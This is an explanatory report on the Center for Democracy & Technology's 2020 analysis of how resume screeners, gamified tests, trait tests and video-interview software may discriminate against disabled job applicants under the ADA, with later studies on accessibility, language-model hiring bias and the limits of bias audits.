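# The 2020 CDT report by Lydia X. Z. Brown and colleagues on hiring algorithms and disability discrimination

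## The report, its authors and the hiring tools it examined

The Center for Democracy & Technology published *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools: Innovative Recruitment or Expedited Disability Discrimination?* in December 2020. The policy report examines software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, and the risks it poses to applicants with disabilities. Its central claim is that many of the tools then on sale fall far short of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main US federal law against disability discrimination. Some come in formats that certain applicants cannot use. Others mark people down for traits that may reflect a disability and have little to do with the job. The report also warns employers who rely on bias audits that the checks vendors run for race and sex probably do not work for disability. It suggests that some products may pose such a serious risk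 that nobody should use them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan US nonprofit that works on technology policy, with its headquarters in Washington and an office in Brussels. In *Public Hearing on Algorithms & Bias*, a statement to a California civil rights council, Brown (2021) said CDT's income came from foundation grants, corporate donations and gifts for particular programs and events. The Ford Foundation supported the hiring report.

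### Who wrote it and how

The report's opening pages list no author, and later writers often cite it as "Brown et al." A footnote in CDT's *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Lydia X. Z. Brown, Ridhi Shetty and Michelle Richardson. Brown and Shetty were policy counsels with CDT's Privacy & Data Project. In *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, Shetty described focusing on how data-driven decisions affect marginalized people's access to jobs, housing and financial services. Brown worked on disability and algorithms in hiring, public benefits, health data and surveillance.

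Brown began working on algorithms and disability before joining CDT. In October 2019, the Georgetown Institute for Tech Law & Policy announced that it had hired Brown, a lawyer and disability advocate, to co-lead its work on algorithmic fairness and disability rights. Brown came from the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, where Brown had defended the educational rights of disabled students. Alexandra Givens, who had started the Georgetown project with Ford Foundation money, then became CDT's chief executive and moved the project there. On a CDT podcast from around New Year 2021, Givens said she had started the project because disability was missing from an otherwise good conversation about racial and gender bias in algorithms. CDT looked like a better platform than a university institute because it had access to Congress and to companies.

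The three authors worked from documents. An endnote names nine of the vendors they researched: Berke, Cappfinity, Harver, Humantelligence, Modern Hire, Plum, Prevue, pymetrics and Traitify. The sources in the notes include product pages, a Traitify test manual, a pymetrics help page, a recorded sales pitch and a press video in which journalists try out an interview tool. The report also reproduces screenshots from November 2020. The authors also used statutes, regulations, published research on disability and work, and guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment provisions. Aaron Konopasky and Azza Altiraifi reviewed the text, and CDT's AI-Disability Rights Advisory Council gave guidance. According to Givens, the council drew on disability groups, lawyers, technical experts and a couple of people with enforcement experience at the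 Justice Department and the EEOC.

The report is a legal analysis. Its authors did not put applicants through the tests or measure selection rates, the share of each group that passes. The report is good evidence of what vendors were advertising in late 2020 but much weaker evidence of how the products behaved, since a trait that appears in a brochure may count for a lot or a little in the actual score. It does not estimate how many disabled applicants any tool screened out. The authors mostly word their claims with these limits in mind, writing that a tool "may" screen someone out or "may well" fail the legal standard.

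### Four kinds of tool

The U.S. Department of Justice defines an algorithm as a set of steps for a computer to accomplish a task, such as searching for certain words in a pile of resumes. Artificial intelligence generally means a computer doing something that a person usually does, such as recognizing facial expressions in a video interview. CDT's phrase "algorithm-driven hiring tools" covers both. The report examines the use of these tools in selecting employees and leaves out other uses, such as deciding who sees a job advertisement.

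Resume screening, the simplest of the four kinds, uses software to search each resume for particular terms or patterns. In the California statement, Brown said such software might reward things like honor societies, elite schools and leadership positions, and might penalize gaps in employment. On the report's opening page, CDT gives the example of a gap caused by cancer treatment.

In face and voice analysis, applicants record video answers to interview questions, and software analyzes their facial movements, choice of words and voice. CDT calls this "face and voice recognition", a term that can mislead because the aim is to rate a person's manner, not to identify them. One product in the report purported to measure facial expression, eye contact, vocal enthusiasm and vocabulary. Citing a 2019 *Washington Post* article, CDT reported that more than 100 employers had used one vendor's tool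 on more than a million applicants.

A gamified test is a simple video game whose play data, such as right and wrong answers and reaction times, are used to measure ability or temperament. In one pymetrics game, red and green dots appear and the applicant should click only on the red ones. The company presented the results as evidence of impulsivity, attention span and the ability to learn from mistakes. Brown's statement describes another game, in which applicants hit the spacebar to blow up a balloon, supposedly to show their appetite for risk.

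Trait tests are online tests of personality or cognitive ability. Traitify's version shows a series of images, and the applicant picks "Me" or "Not Me" for each. The test uses the answers to score emotional stability, openness, conscientiousness, extroversion and other factors. Other trait tests measure vocabulary, problem-solving or "cultural fit", a loose category that includes motivations, life priorities and the applicant's ideal work environment. On the CDT podcast, Brown recalled filling in personality tests for one retail job after another in high school and never getting a callback in four years. Brown did not know why and did not blame the tests. Most rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected either, which is part of the reason evidence in this field is scarce.

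In *Disability Justice and Tech*, Brown (2022) argued that the more complex tools all measure a person against a presumed norm, and that disabled people "by definition" fall outside it. This is a stronger claim than the 2020 report makes or needs. A wheelchair user may answer a personality questionnaire just as anyone else would, and CDT accepts that some people's disabilities will not affect their results. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a test that rewards typical eye contact or reaction times will tend to disadvantage people whose disability makes theirs atypical.

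### How a vendor builds a tool

In the typical procedure CDT describes, the vendor has an employer's current staff take the same test that applicants will later take, and gathers data on how well those employees do their jobs, such as whether they meet their sales quotas. An algorithm then looks for correlations between the test results and the performance data. It may find, for example, that more successful employees score as more "optimistic". The tool then scores applicants on the traits that correlated with success, so the score essentially measures how closely an applicant resembles the employer's current good performers.

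Vendors openly promoted the link between their tests and employee performance as a strength. The pymetrics site advertised algorithms based on the "unique differentiators" of a client's high performers. Traitify's manual compares personality traits with customer satisfaction, managers' ratings, work quality and reliability. Resume screeners often work similarly, using existing employees' records instead of test results.

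Disabled applicants can be screened out because the first step includes too few people with their conditions. Suppose that 200 salespeople play a reaction-time game and the faster players sell somewhat more. Three of them have a condition that slows their responses, but they sell perfectly well. Three records hardly change the correlation, so the tool still counts slowness against everyone, including the next applicant with the same condition. This can happen even if no one enters disability as a variable. Givens made the general point on the podcast that tools trained on the status quo will probably repeat its exclusions.

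Defenders of these products say that human recruiters are biased too, and that a rule at least treats everyone alike. CDT grants that software may make hiring more consistent, but replies that a commercial product reaches far more applicants than one recruiter can, and that managers who would review a recruiter's hiring record for bias may not think to review a program's. Both points are fair, but they only bear on how much harm a bad tool could do. How many tools are bad depends on the staff sample, traits and cut-off score used in each case. As Brown complained in California, workers and their advocates cannot see the training data or how much a score counts in the final decision.

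### How common the tools are, and who is out of work

CDT gave two figures for how widely these tools are used, and both are less certain than they appear. One is that 76% of companies with more than 100 employees use personality tests. The number goes back to a 2015 article, *Ace the Assessment*, in which the psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic applied it to a wider category, "assessment tools such as aptitude and personality tests". In an interview about the article, hosted on ManpowerGroup's website, he put the share at "60 plus percent". He was then chief executive of Hogan Assessments, which sells such tests.

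The other figure is that 33% of businesses use some form of artificial intelligence in hiring and other human resources (HR) work. It comes from a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that a third of HR teams were using some AI "to deliver HR solutions" but did not count hiring separately. The survey was international, with more than 10,400 respondents in 140 countries, according to Josh Bersin's *AI, Robotics, and Cognitive Computing Are Changing Business Faster Than You Thought*. CDT's wording in 2020 was close to the original, but the California statement four months later contained the stronger claim that 33% of businesses used "AI-powered hiring tools".

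A newer survey reports recruiting separately from other HR uses of AI. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association for HR professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. It found that 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% reported it in recruiting. Among the largest organizations, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. SHRM's recap of the findings (2026) lists resume screening, candidate matching and writing job postings among the common recruiting uses, and the survey also counts interview scheduling. Since some of these uses don't involve scoring applicants, the share of employers whose software does so is probably below 27%. Applicants may still encounter such software more often than that figure suggests, because the heaviest users of AI also recruit the most people.

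To show what is at stake, CDT cited a Cornell University report on 2017 data, which put the employment rate at about 37% for people with disabilities and 79% for people without. The most recent official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026), are similar. In 2025, 38.1% of disabled people aged 16 to 64 were employed, compared with 74.8% of those without disabilities. The two sets of figures come from different sources, so they do not show a trend.

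Hiring software cannot account for most of that gap either. A tool can only reject people who apply, and 58% of disabled people of working age were neither employed nor looking for a job in 2025. The unemployment rate is more relevant because it counts only people available for work who have looked for it or are awaiting recall from a layoff. For the same age group, it was 8.8% for disabled people, about twice the 4.1% rate for others, but the figures do not show why. CDT lists several causes unrelated to algorithms, including mistaken beliefs about what disabled people can do, exaggerated fears about the cost of adjustments, and physical barriers at work.

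### The law in outline

The ADA's employment rules apply to private employers with 15 or more employees, to state and local governments, and to employment agencies. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 sets similar rules for the federal government, its contractors and recipients of federal money. Many states and cities also have their own laws. CDT focuses on the ADA because it is the law people most often use to challenge disability discrimination at work.

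The ADA's basic definition of disability is a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits at least one major life activity. CDT reads this broadly to include most medical conditions that affect walking, lifting, seeing, communicating or concentrating. This breadth matters for hiring software because the results of an attention or mood test can reflect conditions, such as ADHD or depression, that an interviewer might not notice.

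What an employer owes such an applicant depends on two further terms. The essential functions of a job are its basic duties. Brown gave the example of a delivery company, which may test would-be drivers on their ability to drive a truck but should not test them on their optimism. A reasonable accommodation is a change to a test or a job that lets a disabled person compete or work on equal terms, and an employer must provide one unless it would cause the business undue hardship. CDT's examples for hiring are modest, such as a live interview in place of a recorded one, written answers, an interpreter, or someone to read a written test aloud. A person who can perform the essential functions with a reasonable accommodation is legally qualified for the job.

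## How the report applies disability law to resume screeners, games and video interviews

CDT bases its legal argument on three ADA rules about hiring tests. Employers must give tests in a form that disabled applicants can take, or accommodate those who can't take them. They must be able to justify any criteria that screen out disabled people, meaning criteria that make someone lose a job opportunity because of a disability. They may not give medical examinations before making a job offer.

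### The three rules

All three rules appear in the U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination*. The accessibility rule comes from two provisions. Under 42 U.S.C. 12112(b)(7), employers must choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested, not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. An employer can therefore mark down an applicant for a typing job for typing slowly, but can't let a hand tremor lower anyone's score on a personality test. Under 12112(b)(5), employers must also make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known limitations.

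The first of these provisions does not cover attention, mood or memory, so applicants with ADHD or depression have to rely on accommodation or on the rule against screening out. For the applicants it does cover, employers must give the test "in the most effective manner", which CDT suggests in an endnote is arguably a higher standard than reasonable accommodation.

The screen-out rule, 12112(b)(6), applies to any qualification standard, employment test or other selection criterion. If a criterion screens out or tends to screen out a disabled person or a class of disabled people, the employer must show that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Most of CDT's examples depend on this rule.

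The ban on medical examinations, in section 12112(d)(2), also stops employers from asking applicants whether they have a disability. They may still ask whether an applicant can perform job-related functions. CDT says the ban may apply to hiring tests that use methods designed for clinical diagnosis, and it cites the 2005 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*. Three brothers who worked for the rent-to-own chain had challenged the tests it required for promotion. These included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which has scales for depression, paranoia and mania. The company argued that it was only measuring personality, and no psychologist had interpreted the answers. The court still held that the MMPI was a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and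 its use hurt the job prospects of people with mental disabilities. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the trial court then ordered the company to remove the test results from its premises.

*Karraker* probably doesn't apply to most of the products CDT examined. The judges relied on EEOC guidance that tests of honesty, preferences and habits are not medical examinations, which would seem to exempt ordinary trait tests. A game may give lower scores to people with ADHD, but the decision depended on the test's design as well as its effect. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a post from the law journal MTTLR, described a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over using the MMPI before a job offer and sided with the Seventh. CDT mentions the rule on medical examinations only briefly, and its argument doesn't depend on it.

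### The screen-out test, step by step

In the earlier example of a reaction-time game for sales jobs, the first step is to ask whether the game screens out an applicant whose condition slows their responses. It does if they miss the cut-off because of the condition. The statute protects "an individual with a disability" as well as a class, so the applicant does not have to show that disabled people as a group do worse. This is one reason a statistical audit may miss a violation.

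The employer must then show that the game is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It could point out that faster players sold more. CDT replies that a correlation with success does not justify a criterion that harms disabled people, and that saving time and money is not legally a business necessity. CDT reads the standard to mean that a test must measure something the job's essential functions require. This reading is plausible, but the ADA does not define business necessity. A careful study linking the game to actual sales work would give the employer a much better defense than a vendor's marketing claims.

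Even with a good study, the next section of the U.S. Code, 12113(a), allows the defense only if reasonable accommodation could not enable the person to meet the standard. CDT gives the example of games that test memory span or information processing. These abilities may well matter to a job, but an employee might make up for a weakness with a calculator or an assistive device. The game score can't show whether an applicant could do this, because they played without the tools they would have at work.

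This last step is the strongest part of CDT's argument because it follows from the words of the statute and needs no data about how any product behaves. CDT says the individual assessment this step requires is "directly in tension" with standardized testing on a mass scale. But an employer that rejects thousands of people by score may never reach this step unless one of them complains.

### Resume screeners

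In CDT's simplest example, cancer treatment leaves an applicant with an employment gap. A rule against gaps screens that person out because of the illness, even though it also rejects people who spent the year traveling. The employer would have to explain why the job requires unbroken employment. That might be possible for a surgeon, whose skills need regular practice, but it is harder to imagine for a warehouse worker.

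Resume screeners trained on past hires may favor the extracurricular activities, work experience or keywords those people shared. A disability may have kept an applicant out of the same activities, especially in combination with other disadvantages, and the applicant may have learned the same skills another way. The resume may even explain how, but CDT worries that software matching familiar patterns will miss the explanation.

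The legal theory is sound in both examples, but a claim based on the gap would be easier to prove. An applicant who lacks a common activity must show that a disability kept them from it and that they lost the job because it was missing from their resume, usually without seeing how the software scored them.

### Games and trait tests

Some applicants cannot take these tests at all. In the pymetrics game with red and green dots, a color-blind applicant may be unable to tell the dots apart, and others may be unable to see the screen or move a mouse. Traitify's "Me" or "Not Me" images create similar barriers. Section 12112(b)(7) forbids the result if an employer reads a slow click caused by a tremor as impulsivity.

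pymetrics did offer alternative settings for ADHD, dyslexia and color blindness. CDT objected that they did nothing for people whose disabilities kept them from playing at all. Most vendors' websites, it found, did not mention that a test might be inaccessible or that employers had to provide an alternative.

Other applicants can finish a test but score badly because of a disability. CDT's best example is a test that asks people to match photographs of faces to emotions, on which autistic people generally do worse than others. If the job does not require this ability, CDT calls the test an illegal criterion. If the job involves responding to customers' feelings, an autistic employee may work out what a customer feels in other ways, so a test based on still photographs is a poor measure of how they would do. CDT's conclusion assumes that the score screens out the applicant or tends to do so.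 The case would be weaker if a recruiter saw the score among many other items and gave it little weight.

A personality test that scores "optimism" or "self-esteem" may screen out some people with depression or anxiety. The employer would then have to show that the trait matters to the job and that a short online test can measure it.

### Video interviews and the need for notice

An applicant who does not speak cannot use a tool that scores recorded spoken answers. Both the barrier and the need for an alternative are obvious. The barrier is harder to recognize when software scores eye contact. CDT describes an autistic applicant who records an interview without expecting the software to consider eye contact with the camera as part of its assessment.

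Employers only have to accommodate limitations they know about, so applicants usually have to ask. An applicant who doesn't know that the software scores eye contact has no reason to ask for an accommodation. This is why CDT says employers and vendors must explain in detail how a tool works before applicants use it. The rule against screening out people with disabilities doesn't depend on what the employer knew, but an applicant who never learns about the scoring is unlikely to bring a claim.

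Notice does not help applicants who are afraid to ask for an accommodation. CDT says many disabled people feel "extreme reluctance" to ask because a request reveals the disability. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, one participant asks employers to spread long interviews over several days but presents this as a scheduling problem. An autistic Reddit user in the same study received no accommodation because the employer had no provision for it, and went ahead with an unpleasant interview. In *Surveilling Suitability*, by Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), 19 people with disabilities discussed AI hiring interviews in focus groups and individual conversations. They felt that the interviews favored typical characteristics and widened the gap between what employers and applicants know. These studies show why people may not ask for help, but they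 are too small to show how often this happens.

### Do personality tests predict performance?

The CDT report says researchers caution that personality tests cannot reliably predict job performance, but the endnote cites only a weak source, an article by Terri Williams on *The Economist*'s executive education site. Psychologists have studied the question for decades, mostly by correlating test scores with later job performance and combining many such studies in meta-analyses.

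These studies can measure performance only among people the employer hired, who often have similar scores, so the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upward. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier researchers had adjusted too much. They concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, may be the best predictor, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists.

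CDT's claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that selection tests have no predictive value, but it is more defensible as a warning about individual applicants. A trait that has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance accounts for only 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in performance between employees. An employer filling thousands of jobs might still gain from testing for that trait, but it would misjudge many applicants. Under the ADA, an applicant can object to being misjudged even if the test works on average.

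An average from a meta-analysis is also weak evidence about a particular vendor's balloon game, which needs evidence of its own. It doesn't show that a test works for people with a particular condition, since there are usually too few of them to affect the result. The finding about structured interviews supports the vendors' view that consistency is valuable, but it also helps their critics, because an employer can ask everyone the same questions without scoring the answers with software.

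### What happened when disabled people took the tests

In November 2024, CDT published a follow-up, *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), that supplied some of the evidence the 2020 report lacked. Between November 2023 and May 2024, 17 people with a range of disabilities took up to eight simulated hiring tests and then gave interviews. Eleven had sought hourly jobs or were likely to, and the other six were lawyers or law students. The tests came from test-preparation websites and included versions of two pymetrics games, a personality questionnaire, an emotion-matching test and a recorded video interview.

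Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one test because of their disability. Another seven scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results came from an arithmetic game in which players pop bubbles containing the right sums before they disappear. Seven people could not complete it, and nine others scored below the fifth percentile. Most of the blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One blind participant completed the balloon game only by using advanced screen-reader functions to read the screen and simulate mouse clicks.

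Participants also had trouble finding accommodations. One website offered 25% more time, and the other offered nothing specific. This supports CDT's 2020 claim that vendors neglect accommodation, although a practice site may differ from the version an employer uses.

Most participants thought the tests discriminated against them and measured their abilities badly. One lawyer, who takes depositions and argues motions in court, scored in the fourth percentile on a game. Some saw advantages in recorded interviews, such as working from home and having time to prepare. A few thought testing could reduce bias if their disability did not affect the result.

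The study is much better evidence of accessibility barriers than of unfair scoring. When a screen reader cannot read a test, there is little doubt about what caused the problem. A low score is harder to interpret, because the researchers had no comparison group of non-disabled people and no data on how well participants did their jobs. On the emotion test, for instance, the 15 people who finished it averaged 31.2 out of 100. Luria and colleagues suggest that the test may be at fault rather than the participants' emotional skill, but they cite the 2020 report for this, so their study does not independently support the report on this point. They also acknowledge that their findings don't generalize to all disabled people and that they don't know how employers use the scores.

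The video results have the same weakness. Software labeled the facial expressions of 14 participants as they answered nine questions. It labeled only one of them "happy" at any point, and about 18% of its labels were "angry". A shotgun blast had disfigured one participant's face, and he said he could not really smile or frown. The labels look absurd as a measure of whether someone suits a job, but they might look just as absurd for non-disabled applicants.

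Face analysis may also be less common than it was when CDT wrote its first report. HireVue, a leading vendor of recorded interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments, though it continued to score what applicants said. Other vendors may not have followed. Scoring speech avoids the problem of eye contact, but Luria and colleagues cite research showing that speech recognition works less well for people with a variety of disabilities, so a program could mark down an answer that it had transcribed incorrectly.

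### Measuring bias in AI resume screening

Newer screeners can use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read whole resumes. Outside researchers can therefore run a test that CDT did not, changing only the disability information in a resume and comparing the results. In an early study, University of Washington researchers (2024) found that ChatGPT ranked resumes lower when they included disability-related honors, such as a disability leadership award. Written instructions not to be ableist reduced the bias for all but one of the disabilities tested.

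In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five models sets of three candidates who were identical except for their answer to a question about disability. All five most often chose the candidate who said they had no disability. One model's stated reason was that this candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations". The experiment shows a clear preference but probably exaggerates its effect on real hiring, because the candidates did not differ in any other way.

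In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models generate 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about job candidates. They found at least one stereotype or other ableist harm in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. The harms they counted included praising candidates as inspirational because of a disability, as well as doubting their competence. The study measured language, so it does not show how many candidates would have lost a job.

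The largest experiment, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), had more moderate results. It tested 29 models on 177 occupations, and each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. The candidates' qualifications varied, and the researchers estimated the effect of disability separately. The 20 models trained to follow instructions, the kind an employer would use, were 6% less likely to choose a disabled candidate than an otherwise identical one. In matched comparisons, that training more than doubled the penalty found in the underlying models. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates with no work experience, which is troubling for people whose disabilities have kept them out of jobs.

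The same study contains the best evidence in favor of the tools. A meta-analysis of earlier experiments, in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications, found that disabled candidates received 41% fewer positive responses. One of those experiments found a 26% difference. Both figures are far larger than the models' 6%, which suggests that replacing a biased recruiter with a language model could sometimes help a disabled applicant.

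The comparison is rough, since choosing between two resumes differs from deciding whether to call someone back. The models were also told that the candidate had a disability. CDT was more concerned about software that isn't told this but penalizes an employment gap, a slow reaction or an averted gaze, and a small penalty for a stated disability does not rule out these other penalties. Wang and colleagues warn that widespread use of language models could repeat the same bias across the labor market. For disability, however, the effect varied from model to model, and some favored disabled candidates, so an applicant's chances may depend on which model the employer uses.

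## Why bias audits miss disability, and what the report asks of employers and vendors

By 2020, some vendors were auditing their hiring software for discrimination against women and people of color, and pymetrics had put its testing code online. CDT warned that these audits "likely do not work for disability". The endnote for this claim cites only a *Slate* article by Givens, CDT's own chief executive, so the claim depends on CDT's reasoning, which is mostly arithmetic and holds up well.

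### The four-fifths rule

A common type of audit compares groups' selection rates. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a test passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70 and the test fails. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audit law, explains that a low ratio is only a reason to investigate further. CDT says that when a tool fails, the vendor adjusts it until the rates are closer.

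CDT's first objection is that disabilities are too varied to average. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for a job that uses a hiring test ten of them cannot take.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Disabled, unaffected by the test | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| Disabled, unable to take the test | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All disabled applicants | 100 | 27 | 27% |

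The impact ratio is 27% divided by 30%, or 0.90, so the tool passes even though it excluded all ten. It could exclude 20 of the 100 disabled applicants and still pass with a ratio of 0.80. The ADA's screen-out rule protects each of them individually, so a passing ratio would not excuse the employer. The EEOC later took the same view, according to Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*.

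An auditor who looks at smaller groups soon has too few people to draw conclusions from. Suppose three of the ten are blind. Even a fair test with a 30% selection rate would reject all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), so their rejection proves little. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) made this argument two years before CDT did. It noted that discrimination against a subgroup may not show up in overall figures, and that there is rarely enough data to test every subgroup.

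CDT points out that autistic people's experiences differ widely, and that a disability may affect the same person differently from day to day. So even when an audit examines one condition at a time, an average for autistic applicants can hide a few people whom the test treats badly, just as an average for all disabled applicants can.

Many applicants also keep their disabilities private. If the ten excluded people in the example did not disclose theirs, the audit would count them as non-disabled. The selection rate would then be 30% for applicants counted as disabled (27 of 90) and 29.7% for everyone else (270 of 910), so the tool would appear to favor disabled people slightly. NBC DFW reported a survey in which 56% of disabled workers did not disclose their need for accommodations. The survey came from Inclusively, a company that sells workplace personalization software, and it covered workers,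 so it is only a rough guide to what applicants do.

Averages have hidden racial disparities in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The study did not examine disability, where the groups are smaller and the data scarcer.

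Statistical audits can still be useful. A tool that fails the four-fifths rule for disabled applicants as a whole probably has a serious problem, and a large vendor might have enough data to study a common condition. CDT's argument shows only that employers can't treat a passing result as proof that a tool doesn't discriminate.

### Why deleting disability data is not enough

A vendor cannot prevent bias by leaving disability out of the data if the data contain proxies, meaning other information that tends to accompany a disability. For example, a resume screener that has learned to mark down employment gaps will reject an applicant who took time off for cancer treatment, even without any record of the illness. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites research showing that leaving out disability, an approach known as "fairness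 through unawareness", fails disabled candidates for the same reason.

Deleting the data prevents some direct discrimination. Kamruzzaman and Kim found that language models were less likely to choose candidates who declined to answer a disability question than those who said they had no disability. An employer could prevent this by hiding the answers from the model. But an employer that keeps no disability data cannot check for disability bias.

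*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes keeping protected data for audits but never using it in scoring. Its method tests whether individual decisions would have been different if a protected characteristic had been different, and sends suspicious ones to a person for review. This is easier with resumes than with game-based tests, because an auditor can delete a disability award from a resume but can't know how quickly someone with a tremor would have clicked without the tremor.

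### What CDT asks of employers and vendors

CDT took the framework for its recommendations from *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US coalition, released these principles on July 29, 2020, and announced them in *Civil Rights Groups Call for Strong Guardrails in Hiring Assessment Technologies* (2020). CDT was one of 26 signatories, along with the ACLU and the NAACP. The principles already warned that statistical audits alone could not protect disabled applicants. CDT's report added detailed advice on disability under four of the headings: nondiscrimination, job-relatedness, notice and explanation, and auditing. A fifth heading covers government oversight. The coalition's work led to a longer set of proposals, *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), which also covered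 recordkeeping, legal liability and enforcement.

Under the principles on nondiscrimination, organizations should look for discriminatory patterns in their models and accommodate disabled applicants. CDT adds that people with various disabilities should help design and test the tools. This is probably its least expensive proposal, since one blind tester could have found many of the screen-reader failures in CDT's 2024 study without any statistics. No team can include people with every disability, so CDT also tells vendors to prepare alternative tests in advance and give their results equal weight.

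To keep tests related to the job, CDT suggests measuring how applicants would approach a task, such as increasing sales, rather than a mood, such as how hopeful they feel about sales prospects. It also says employers should identify the skills that each function of the job requires, test only those skills, and ask experts how a disability might distort the results.

The pymetrics method shows how far a vendor could be from analyzing each job and testing only the relevant skills. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees from random people in its database. Such a model learns how the chosen employees differ from other players, but those differences may have nothing to do with how well they work. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. Vendors would find it harder to sell a standard set of games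 if each client had to analyze the job first and limit the test to the skills it requires.

According to a document on the EEOC website, a 2022 SIOP task force called for AI-based assessments to be clearly related to the job and to produce fair, consistent scores. Consistent scores would be hard to achieve for an applicant whose symptoms vary from day to day.

To give applicants notice and an explanation, CDT asks employers to describe in simple language how a tool may interpret traits related to disability, what alternatives exist and how to request them. If the results suggest that a disability would prevent someone from doing the job, the employer should be prepared to explain how the tool reached them. The employer should then ask whether the applicant could do the job with accommodations. This would add the individual assessment that the ADA requires to an automated process, but only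 if the employer already knows about the disability.

CDT recommends regular audits before and after a tool goes into use, preferably by an independent auditor who publishes the methods and results. It calls for qualitative analysis as well as statistics. Disabled experts in algorithms and employment discrimination would consider how each part of a test might misrepresent people with different conditions, and applicants could give anonymous feedback. In the example above, reviewers could find the barrier this way even if only one of the 1,000 applicants faced it. But two experts might disagree, and CDT does not say what would count as passing.

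CDT also says that mitigation may be impossible for some tools, and that these may be inappropriate to use at all. It does not name any such tool or say how an employer would recognize one. The recommendation would be easier to follow with a practical test, such as whether the vendor can explain which job skill each score measures.

### The alternative track

CDT's most original proposal is to make the automated test optional for everyone. Applicants could choose an ordinary hiring process without giving a reason, so disabled people would not have to disclose a disability. The employer would also send a percentage of all candidates through that process. That way, recruiters could not assume that everyone in it was disabled or had something to hide.

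The candidates whom the employer assigned to the alternative would also serve as a control group if they were chosen at random. If 30% of them got interviews but only 15% of those who had asked for the alternative did, the employer would have a reason to investigate. The gap would not prove bias, since people who avoid a test may differ in other ways. A small employer would rarely have enough candidates for a useful comparison.

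Human reviewers may also be less fair than the software they replace, as the field experiments with fictitious applications suggested. Many people who opted out would have disabilities that a recruiter could notice in an interview, and sending other candidates through the same track would not stop the recruiter from reacting to those disabilities.

A more obvious objection is the staff time that individual review would require. Bommasani and colleagues counted an average of 2,404 applications per position in the pymetrics data and judged it infeasible for people to review them all. The software did not recommend about 42% of applications, or roughly 1,000 per position. At ten minutes each, reviewing these would take a recruiter almost 170 hours. Reviewing only the applicants who asked for an alternative would take much less time, but it would miss anyone who did not realize the test put them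 at a disadvantage. CDT recognizes this conflict between individual assessment and mass screening but does not estimate the cost of resolving it.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, has accepted part of CDT's case, warning that a tool designed to eliminate race or sex bias may not address disability bias. It also relayed the EEOC's suggestion that employers consult neurocognitive psychologists about tests of personality and cognition. The vendors' position is harder to judge because CDT quotes their marketing and help pages but does not report asking them to respond to its criticisms.

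### Advice to job-seekers

CDT advises disabled applicants to keep notes on the tests they take, any features that cause problems, the help they would need and whether the employer offered it. It advises those who are rejected to ask for an explanation and, if the answer is unclear, to contact a legal aid organization. CDT says they may have grounds for an EEOC complaint if the employer broke the accessibility or screen-out rules.

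The advice is sensible for someone who could not finish a test, but less useful to someone who finished and never learned that the software had scored their eye contact. According to the civil rights principles, effective oversight cannot depend on applicants knowing they have been wronged.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, relies on the kind of statistical audit that CDT had criticized. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess candidates for hiring or promotion unless the tools undergo an independent bias audit every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

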